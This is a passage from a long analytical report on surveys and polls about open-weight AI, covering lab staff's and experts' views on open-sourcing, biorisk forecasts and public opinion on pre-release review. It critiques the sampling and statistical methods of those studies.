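| The other four | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Schuett and colleagues published the mean and standard error for each of the three sectors, but not how many people in each sector gave each answer. (A standard error estimates how far a group's mean would typically be from the true mean if the group were a random sample.) The table shows the only set of counts that fits both those figures and the survey's overall totals.

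The three sector means are within 0.12 of each other, but lab staff were more divided than academics and civil society respondents. Sixteen of the 25 lab staff strongly agreed (64%), compared with 11 of the 22 academics and civil society respondents (50%). Four lab staff disagreed (16%), compared with two of the 22 (9%). If the one lab respondent who strongly disagreed had strongly agreed, the lab mean would have been 1.40, the highest of the three.

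Lab staff had a mean of 1.24 (standard error 0.25), and academics and civil society together had a mean of 1.32 (standard error 0.19). The difference is −0.08, with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.19²) = 0.31 and a 95% interval from −0.70 to 0.54. The answers are consistent with no difference, but also with lab staff being moderately less or more supportive than the others.

Because respondents were chosen deliberately rather than at random, the interval is only a rough guide to how much the result depends on a few individuals. With groups this small, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take around 200 people in each group.

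The comparison between men and women has the same weakness. The 32 men had a mean of 1.38 and the 14 women 1.07, a gap of 0.31 with an interval from −0.41 to 1.03. Five people did not give their gender. Women had the higher mean on 38 of the 50 statements, so the open-sourcing statement was an exception. But if one woman had answered "strongly agree" instead of "somewhat disagree", the women's mean would have been 0.21 higher.

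### Did lab staff agree more overall?

Lab staff had the lowest mean of the three sectors on statement 37, but Schuett and colleagues report the opposite order across the whole questionnaire, with overall means of 1.54 for labs, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Lab staff agreed with the statements significantly more than either of the other groups. GovAI concluded that the experts closest to the technology seemed to agree most.

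This finding is doubtful because the overall means do not match the paper's appendix. Averaging the appendix's 50 statement means gives 1.42 for labs, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia, making academia's the highest. Weighting each statement by the number of lab staff who answered it raises the lab figure only to 1.44. The number of lab staff is 25 in both the text and the appendix, so a difference in who was included can't explain the gap.

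The significance test is also flawed. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every answer from one group with every answer from the other and counts how often the first group's answer is higher, with ties counting as half. If the groups hold similar views, the count should be about half the number of pairs. The test assumes that the answers are independent, but the 25 lab staff gave about 1,100 answers between them, and someone who tends to agree with statements will do so across many of them. Ignoring this makes a chance difference look much more convincing than it is.

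*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports an impossible result for its comparison of lab staff with civil society, a Mann-Whitney U of 1,106,715. U cannot exceed the number of pairs of answers between the two groups. With 50 statements, the 25 lab staff could give at most 1,250 answers and the 13 civil society respondents at most 650, which makes 812,500 pairs. Either the reported number is wrong or the test compared different groups from the ones described. Until someone reruns the analysis, the survey is not reliable evidence that lab staff agree more with the statements.

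### Differences on single statements

For each statement, the researchers also ran a chi-squared test, which compares each group's answers with those expected if the groups did not differ. Of the 47 people in the three sectors, six disagreed with statement 37. If sector made no difference, about 3.2 of those six would be expected among the 25 lab staff. The actual number was four, a difference well within chance.

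At the usual 5% threshold, about two or three of the 50 statements would show a "significant" difference even if the groups held identical views. Schuett and colleagues therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, the next with 0.05 / 49, and so on until one fails. This reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss, especially in a small survey. No statement showed a significant difference between sectors after the correction.

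The table shows some of the larger gaps, with statement 37 for comparison. "Others" means academics and civil society together, and the intervals are calculated as before.

| What labs should do, in short | Lab staff | Others | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not open-source powerful models without showing it is safe | 1.24 | 1.32 | −0.08 | −0.70 to 0.54 |
| Strongly consider API-only deployment | 1.08 | 1.47 | −0.39 | −0.95 to 0.17 |
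| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 | −0.68 | −1.27 to −0.09 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | −0.55 | −0.98 to −0.12 |
| Give independent researchers API access | 1.38 | 0.90 | 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.99 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 to 1.70 |

Lab staff were less supportive than academics and civil society of telling governments and of pausing, and more supportive of giving other researchers access. Only three of the 50 statements have intervals for the difference between groups that exclude zero, all of them in this table, and chance alone would produce about that many. The pattern is still plausible, since lab staff would have to follow the rules and may trust fellow researchers more than officials.

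The statement most relevant to open weights is the one on API-only deployment. Lab staff supported it less than other respondents did, although the interval is wide enough for the true difference to be zero. Staff at closed labs should have supported it more than anyone if they wanted rules that hampered open competitors. One possible reason for their lower support is that the rule would also have limited their own companies, for example by discouraging them from installing a model on a large customer's servers.

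### Who the lab respondents were

Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft. About 13 of the 25 lab respondents were unnamed, and some of them may have worked at those companies. But at least 11 of the 25 were from DeepMind, so the lab mean depends heavily on one company. It can't show how staff at Meta, the lab most associated with open release at the time, felt about the statement.

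The researchers also chose people with a track record in AI safety and governance, and mostly did not invite staff who built or sold products or ran the servers. The named DeepMind respondents include Toby Shevlane, who had published a paper on "structured access", which means letting people use a model without giving them a copy. At least four of the eleven later signed a July 2026 petition, described below, calling for ways to control the pace of AI development.

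The survey compares safety and governance specialists at labs with similar specialists elsewhere. The two groups read the same papers and some of them have probably worked together, so it would be surprising if they disagreed much. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the thousands of other people at these companies think.

### How an employer's business could affect the answers

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. Critics, including the Trump administration's AI adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms from competition. Many lab employees own shares in their company, so a rule that held back free alternatives could make them richer, which would push up their support for statement 37.

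Other businesses have the opposite incentive. The rule would hinder a company that gives away weights to attract developers. Chip makers gain from every additional model that needs hardware, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes of Nvidia. Staff at a closed lab might also dislike a rule that could lead to government oversight of their own releases.

Companies' positions can be hard to infer from their business models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI on the closed side and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face on the open side, but OpenAI also publishes an open-weight model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter dated 24 July 2026, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". That day, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026)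 counted 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. By 27 July OpenAI and Google had signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas Statement 37 puts it on the company releasing the model. A Google employee who strongly agreed with the statement in 2023 may therefore now work for a company that has endorsed nearly the opposite position.

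Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and conceded that a ban on US firms using them would protect American AI companies from competition. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This requirement resembles the condition in statement 37, except that it applies equally to Anthropic's own products. A company's public statement can't show whether the view is sincere, commercially convenient, or both.

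Staff do not always share their employer's view. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of leading researchers at OpenAI and other companies who have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. People may also choose an employer because of what they already believe. Someone who fears open release might join a closed lab for that reason, and a survey would then find a link between employer and opinion even though the employer had not influenced that opinion.

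Better evidence would need separate results for each company, including those that publish weights. If business interests affect answers, Meta's staff should support statement 37 less than Anthropic's staff in the same jobs. Surveying the same people before and after they changed jobs, or before and after their company changed its policy, would help separate the employer's influence from the employee's choice of employer. A survey could also randomly assign respondents a question about a rule that binds only their own company or one that binds only competitors. Staff who care only about safety should answer both versions similarly, while a large gap would suggest self-interest, or at least more trust in their own colleagues than in competitors' staff.

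### Later polls of lab staff

No known survey from 2024 to 2026 asked frontier-lab employees about open weights. The 25 lab staff surveyed in 2023 remain the only such group with published answers on the question. Several recent efforts to collect lab employees' opinions covered other subjects.

Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public in 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Its other main findings are about productivity and jobs. The staff sample had 1,334 people (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, 2026), more than fifty times the size of the 2023 lab group. A company could therefore measure its employees' views on open weights quite precisely, although staff might be guarded in a poll run by their employer.

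An anonymous survey run by an outsider might get franker answers. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, and Coventry University have opened one to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its listed topics are staff concerns, how companies evaluate them and what stops people from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. This protects respondents, but it would also rule out the comparison needed to test whether business interests affect their answers.

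The July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its core request did not mention open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the request and gives a count of 1,324 signatories. A slightly earlier copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A petition lists only supporters, so the smaller number from Meta could reflect less support, less publicity or more fear of displeasing their employer.

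The news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who worried about releasing the models at all, including through an API. They would presumably oppose publishing the weights as well, but they were not a representative sample of either company's staff, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how many staff share this fear.

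## Experts on bans and on how much risk closed weights remove

The 2023 survey's statement on open-sourcing concerned what companies should do voluntarily. There is less evidence on what experts think of legal bans and how much harm they expect closed weights to prevent. It comes from an opinion website, a survey about safeguards in general and a set of forecasts about epidemics.

### A poll on banning some open models

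YouCongress, a website where people vote on policy questions, has a poll on whether to ban any future open-source model that "can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calls it a poll of AI experts and reports that they are split. He mentions it in one sentence of background, without vote counts, in a paper about how bond prices move when companies release AI models.

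Many of the experts counted in this split may never have seen the question. *Tackling Moloch*, the post that introduced the site, describes the voting procedure. Registered users can vote directly or choose delegates. If three of a user's five delegates are in favour and two against, the site counts the user as in favour, unless the user votes directly. Public figures can be counted without taking part, because anyone's vote can be inferred from a sourced quotation that someone else adds. AI now searches for quotations on each new topic, and people check them. Public figures can have their entries changed or deleted, but only if they know the entries exist.

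Until September 2025, the site also opened each vote with opinions that AI had written on behalf of well-known people, which it called digital twins. Users could replace these with real quotations. Björkegren dates the poll to 2025 without giving a month, so some of the opinions behind the split may have been AI-written guesses.

Real quotations can also leave it unclear how someone would vote on the ban, as some that Björkegren collects elsewhere in his paper show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, called open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe", so it is safe to assume that he would vote for the ban. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as "just not wise", but he did not mention a ban, and people can think something unwise without wanting it banned. The researcher Gary Marcus called the regulation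 of open-source AI the most important unresolved issue of the near term, which is compatible with either vote.

The poll also has no sampling frame and no response rate. The public figures in it have all spoken about the subject and been quoted by someone, so those with mild views or none will mostly be missing. A user can shift the result by adding ten quotations from one side. The total changes with every vote, so any count would be accurate only on the day it was taken. The poll is decent evidence that prominent people have argued both ways, but it can't show what share of experts favours a ban.

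The question would have been ambiguous even with a better sample. A model that explains how viruses reproduce "can be used" by someone making a weapon, and so can a textbook. A respondent who reads the phrase that broadly will see a ban on nearly every capable model, while another will think only of a model that gives a beginner decisive help. The split on a legal ban also doesn't mean that the 84.3% agreement of 2023 has eroded, since that was about a norm for labs. Someone who rejected the norm for ordinary models might still support banning the few that help with nerve agents.

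Much of the disagreement about bans is over whether they would work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for outlawing open-weight models that fail a government safety assessment. Critics usually object that only bad actors would then have them. The article replies that bad actors would still have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. This argument is reasonable for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but weaker for a well-funded group with its own machines and a copy from a foreign site. Ordinary businesses would obey first, so they would lose the benefits of the model before the ban hindered bad actors.

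The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes banning all open models from China because American start-ups and scientists use them regularly. It wants the law to regulate conduct instead of code. Someone could oppose that ban and still want to outlaw any model, from any country, that gives too much help with weapons in testing. A poll that asked experts about "a ban on open models" would not separate their views on the two bans.

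### How experts rate safeguards

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts more careful questions about which safeguards work, for their paper *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Of the 303 experts invited, 76 (25%) completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish. Those invited worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Lead author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI.

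The sample was purposive, and few people from industry replied. The published percentages imply that about 6 of the 52 people invited from industry responded, against 31 of 114 academics and 30 of 103 people from non-profits. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this could tilt the answers towards caution. The respondents did include people who study open models closely, such as Elizabeth Seger and Stephen Casper, who each led a paper on open release described earlier.

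Respondents used the five-point agreement scale to rate whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons and public-health threats, and discrimination. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible", and at the end they picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. The questions covered only very large models, trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the time, these probably included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had open weights.

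The measure closest to open release was "deploying powerful models in stages". A company would have to start with a few users and widen API access as monitoring made it more confident, before it could open-source a model. The paper's text gives no percentages for this measure. Uuk and colleagues chose eight priority measures by how strongly experts agreed that a measure worked and how often they put it in their top ten. Staged deployment is not among the eight, so it must have done worse than audits and risk assessments on at least one of those criteria.

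The table has four of the eight measures. The ranges run from the risk where the fewest experts agreed to the risk where the most did. The last column, which is not from the survey, describes what happens to each measure once a developer publishes the weights.

| Measure | Experts agreeing that it works | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and security threats | 70–91% | The developer sees only what others report |
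| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | Already done, but the developer can't act on later findings by withdrawing the model |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% | The same |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Users can leave them out |

A low score for staged deployment wouldn't show that experts think open release is harmless. The measure combined a gradual launch for every model with an extra requirement for open ones, so respondents had to rate the two together. The team had kept them separate in June 2024, when it tested 37 measures on 15 attendees of a conference held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group in California. One of those measures was to release weights only if no substantial harm had emerged during a long enough period of API access. It ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The team then cut the list to 27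 and merged this measure into the general one, so the main survey had no item specifically about publishing weights.

Open models came up in the written comments instead. A conference attendee doubted that labelling AI-generated content would do much, because "bad actors have open source alternatives". In the main survey, some experts questioned whether unlearning, the removal of a specific ability from a trained model, would help much with open models. Others proposed restricting open access to models above certain risk thresholds. The paper doesn't report how many did.

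Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law would require every measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This removes the main worries people have about a ban, and they caution that agreeing a measure would reduce a risk is not the same as supporting its adoption. An expert could strongly agree that staged release reduces the risk of bioweapons but oppose requiring it, because of the cost to small developers or because no competent regulator exists. The scale also records how sure respondents are that a measure has an effect, not how large the effect is, so "strongly agree" could mean that the measure removes most of the danger or reliably removes 5% of it.

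### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gathered forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then revised the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

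| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the safeguards cut the risk estimate by 0.85 percentage points, which cancels about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. They included keeping the weights of frontier models closed, defences by AI companies against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden requests), and a law making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The closed-weights condition is easy to miss because it appears further down the summary, and the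 list of key findings mentions only the other two safeguards.

The institute treated closed weights and jailbreak defences as a single measure, with DNA screening as the other, so it has no estimate for closed weights alone, and the 0.85 points can't serve as one. Pairing them makes some sense, because jailbreak defences do little for a model that people can download and retrain, and closed weights do little if anyone can trick the chatbot.

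Even the combined share of risk reduction credited to closed weights and jailbreak resistance depends on whether they are counted before or after DNA screening. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 1.25% without safeguards, 0.8% with closed and jailbreak-resistant models, 0.6% with DNA screening and 0.4% with everything. The rules on models remove 0.45 points if they are introduced first, but only 0.2 if they are introduced after screening. Screening stops a person with a dangerous recipe whether it came from an open model, a closed one or a library, so the better screening works, the less closed weights can add.

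The forecasters may also have assumed other precautions. Governments that required closed weights and DNA screening would probably take biosecurity seriously in other ways too, with better surveillance and faster vaccines. A forecaster who pictured that world would give a low number partly because of those other measures. The summary's wording, that forecasts change "depending on mitigation measures being in place", doesn't rule this out. A rule for "frontier" models also might not cover an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier but knows more virology than any model did when the experts answered.

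That last case is plausible, because the experts badly underestimated the pace of AI. Most thought that no model would match the top virology team until after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Open models trail the leading models by months, so a downloadable model has probably matched the team since then, and a law passed now could not recall it. The experts would not necessarily say 1.5% now, because a model passing the test so early might persuade some of them that it was a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

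In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected beginners' work in a molecular biology laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the outcome. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged into a much narrower range once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Some of the earlier disagreement was evidently about facts. Disagreement over open weights may be less factual, since people who agree on the facts can still want different rules.

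The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, leading forecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, in 2026, the institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). An earlier question, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), was about the benchmark scores that open-source and proprietary models would reach by 2030. Both questions are relevant to open weights, but the answers are predictions and don't show whether panellists support restrictions.

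### From a risk estimate to a rule

Suppose that a developer publishing its weights would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, a number invented here because the study doesn't supply one. Withholding the weights for a year would then prevent 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths on average. If another developer publishes a similar model after three months, the average falls to 25. This is the marginal risk argument, and it is why a forecast about a law binding every frontier developer can't be used to estimate what a single company would achieve by withholding its own weights.

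Users also lose less from withholding, because they wait only the same three months for an equivalent. So the rival's release isn't by itself a reason to publish. It does give more weight to burdens that don't shrink, such as the work of drafting and enforcing a rule. It also makes the case for withholding depend on what people do with the delay. On these numbers, three months are worth about 25 lives if nobody does anything, but they could be worth far more if DNA suppliers start to screen orders in that time.

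The 46 experts were not asked to weigh the benefits of open weights against the risks. In its July 2026 letter, Microsoft compares open weights with open-source software, which the largest technology companies and the US military rely on. It argues that open models would spread AI to every sector and give Americans more control over the technology they use. The letter comes from companies with something to sell, but the benefits are real enough that a sensible decision has to count them. They are hard to compare with the harm from an epidemic. Someone who accepts the institute's numbers might still favour release because a hospital needs a model it can run itself, or because they fear a few companies controlling AI more than a 0.1-point rise in the risk of an epidemic.

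Björkegren compared yields on US government bonds around 23 open-weight releases and 24 closed ones. From fifteen trading days before a release to fifteen after, yields on 30-year bonds rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around the open releases and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 around the closed ones. In theory, long-term interest rates rise if investors expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, because both make saving for the future less worthwhile. On that reading, investors took open releases to make extreme outcomes more likely, but the data can't show whether they expected the good extreme or the bad one. Björkegren also allows for more ordinary explanations, such as firms borrowing more to build on open models or the releases coinciding with other news.

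People who have thought hard about open weights often separate their forecasts from their views on a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that open-weight AI probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but favors waiting for that to become clear over spending political capital on an immediate ban. A survey that asked only whether open weights have a future would record this pessimism but miss the opposition to an immediate ban.

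*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* begins with Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. It then considers whether an open-weight model of that ability would be bad and, separately, whether people should campaign against its release. Someone might think the release would be bad but that people shouldn't campaign against it, and instead put their effort into DNA screening, which works the same way whether the weights are open or closed.

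## Public polls on open-sourcing and on review before release

Unlike the specialists in the surveys described so far, most voters don't know what it means to publish a model's weights. Only one known poll has asked the general public directly about open-sourcing powerful models. Many more have asked whether somebody should check such models before release. Large majorities say yes, but that doesn't necessarily mean they oppose open weights.

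### The 2023 poll on open-sourcing

From 2 to 6 September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution about AI. The institute's press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, gives the supporting answer as "we should open source powerful AI models" and notes that respondents read brief arguments first. The press release doesn't reproduce those arguments or break the result down by party.

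The 24-point lead has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain it. The other 30% took neither side, and most of them presumably said they weren't sure. Supporters would have needed at least eight in ten of them to draw level. But the opponents' 47% is not a majority, and the institute's phrase "2:1 margin" leaves out nearly a third of the sample.

The institute wrote the question itself. It noted that open-sourcing usually means publishing a model's weights, but it expected few respondents to know what weights were, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". The loss of precision may have been more than slight. Respondents who knew the term from free software such as Firefox would have associated it with something familiar and harmless, and those who had never heard it would have had only the arguments on the screen to go by. Neither group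 would necessarily have realised that release is irreversible.

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a second press release from the same survey, reports that when voters had to choose a priority, 65% chose keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and 22% chose providing its benefits to everyone. The 22% is almost the same as the 23% who supported open-sourcing, but the 65% is far above the 47% who opposed it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the sample prioritized keeping AI from bad actors but did not oppose open-sourcing. Some of them may have thought the two were compatible. Others probably had no opinion on open source.

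The institute that sponsored the survey wanted a particular result. AI Impacts labels it a pro-caution advocacy organisation, and the institute itself writes that the field needs a body "to both gauge and shape public opinion". It also tells politicians that they have an incentive to back policies that slow AI down, because most voters want them. The institute chose the arguments that respondents read, and no one with the opposite interest has asked the public the same question. The 47% may still be accurate, and YouGov, which ran the survey, has a reputation to protect.

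Most voters in the survey did not seem to share the suspicion, described earlier, that closed-model companies call for safety rules to hold back competitors. Asked about companies that advocate strict safety controls, 68% thought the companies were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest.

### Later polls that touched on open models

The institute returned to the subject, less directly, in a poll of 1,040 Americans that TIME reported on in late June 2024. TIME wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no percentage. It described open-source AI as the release of a model's source code, which is different from releasing its weights. Given a choice between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, 75% of Democrats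 and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. Because the alternative was speed, the answers don't show what voters thought of openness.

In July 2024 the institute asked nearly 1,000 people about positions that Donald Trump and his allies had taken. J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, had argued that open-source AI protects free speech. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, describes a choice between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Robertson concludes that few people share the free-speech argument for open models. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because respondents who favoured free speech also had to accept a model that the pollster had called less secure. Robertson also reports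 that only 31%, apparently of Trump voters, agreed with Vance that open source was an answer to political bias in AI. The rest didn't necessarily disagree with him, since 30% of Trump voters were unsure on a neighbouring question about power generation.

The institute's questions about exports also bear on open weights. TIME reported that 63% of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports 63% and 15%, with 23% saying they didn't know, from a poll of 1,228 people on 19 to 21 January 2025. Anyone who posts weights on a public website makes them available in China too, so a strictly enforced export ban would stop American companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. The 2025 poll's case against the ban mentioned that it would be hard to enforce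 "without threatening open source AI models", but that clause came near the end of a paragraph about innovation and small companies, and many respondents may have missed it.

In the institute's polls, voters have consistently ranked security above access, but the wording has changed each time. In January 2025, 52% prioritized keeping powerful models out of the hands of America's enemies, and 27% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public. In June 2026 the split was 71% to 17%, but the institute had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option, which gave people another reason to choose it. The increase therefore can't be attributed to the better open models that appeared in between.

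Those models came mainly from China. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, while the institute's poll was under way, and became famous about a week later. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from a group that favours AI regulation, surveyed 2,076 registered voters on 13 to 15 February. Respondents were told that China's latest models were now on par with American ones. Offered three answers, 47% chose the one about a threat to US national security, 30% chose the one about China overtaking the US economy, and 23% said they were not concerned. The question did not mention that anyone could download the models, so the answers are about China's progress and could have been the same if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret.

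People who already use AI seemed more open to Chinese models. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. In the survey, 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to adopt Chinese language models. More than half of both groups would do so only if the model ran on infrastructure outside China. In practice, that condition depends on open weights, because an American company can run a Chinese model on American servers only if it can get a copy. Respondents were not asked whether companies should release models openly, but they valued something that open release makes possible.

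*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot set off an argument in Silicon Valley in July 2026 over whether the US government should ban Chinese open-source models. No public poll on such a ban is known. A few weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 36% of US adults thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were unsure. Either belief could lead to support for a ban. Someone who thinks China is ahead might support a ban for fear of depending on Chinese models, or oppose it because they think American companies would be foolish to give those models up.

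Supporters of open models have mostly surveyed businesses and developers. *Research* (Angert, 2023), a release from OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, reports that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models to be open. In the same survey, 83% thought open models important for transparency and security in business, and 70% thought them important for fair competition and for giving the UK its own AI capabilities. The respondents used AI at work, and OpenUK, an industry group with an interest in the outcome, asked them about the advantages of openness.

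OpenUK published its results on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. For the same summit, the government had paid the firm Deltapoll to survey the public in nine countries. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) reports that 76% of people in the UK agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe. The lowest figure was 59%, in Japan. The views of British managers and the British public don't necessarily conflict, because a manager who wants open models can also want experts to test them first.

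The institute that asked about open-sourcing in 2023 did not ask about it in its three later questionnaires discussed here, from January 2025, January 2026 and June 2026. The last had 35 questions, several of them about reviewing models before release.

### Polls on review before release

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation deals with the public's unfamiliarity by briefing people before asking for their view. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an online survey of 1,202 American adults, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents received a short briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, and were asked how convincing they found each argument and then what they would do. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text. The briefing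 in the survey's first round (Program for Public Consultation, 2024) was generous to AI, mentioning life-saving drugs, earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth.

One proposal would require certain AI programs to pass a government test before use. The test would check for bias, security vulnerabilities and possible breaches of regulations. Arguments against it included that excessive caution would hurt innovation and that private companies can deal with risks faster than the government. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, while between 77% and 84% found the supporting ones convincing. The test was favoured by 79%, compared with 81% in 2024. At least 48% of the sample (69 + 79 − 100) found the most persuasive objection convincing but still favoured the test, so most supporters had at least considered its costs.

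Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%) both favoured the test more than the sample as a whole, so independents favoured it less. Support was lower in strongly Republican states (74%) than in strongly Democratic ones (85%), even though Republicans favoured the test at least as much as Democrats did.

The proposal covered only programs that make decisions that greatly affect people's lives, in fields such as healthcare, banking, hiring and criminal justice. A general language model posted online would not need the test until, for example, a bank used it to decide on loans, and then the bank would presumably have to make sure it passed. Such a law could therefore coexist with completely open weights. Of the same respondents, 78% favoured letting the government audit programs already in use and requiring the company to fix any problems. Repairs would be harder to enforce for an open-weight model,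 although the government could still order the bank to stop using its copy.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked a broader question in its *National AI Toplines* (December 2025). It surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November 2025, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. Respondents chose whether companies building advanced AI should have to meet "minimum national safety standards" before releasing a new model or be "allowed to determine for themselves" whether it is safe enough. Overall, 86% chose required standards, 7% chose company discretion and 8% were not sure. Republicans (82%) favoured required standards nearly as much as Democrats (87%) and independents (88%).

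Respondents had just answered questions about whether they trusted technology companies to put safety first (70% did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% said yes), which may have nudged some towards the first option. But voters don't seem to have been expressing support for regulation in general. Asked about business as a whole, 45% worried more that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it would regulate too little. For AI, 68% worried that it would regulate too little. The difference was larger among Republicans, with 25% worried about too little regulation of business and 62% about too little regulation of AI.

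The closest match in 2026 comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June with a margin of error of 4.2 points. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review, according to the Star-Telegram. The institute asked about review in several ways, and most of its questions gave an argument for each side.

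| What voters chose between | For the stricter option | For the looser option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models before release, for or against | 59% | 23% | 18% |
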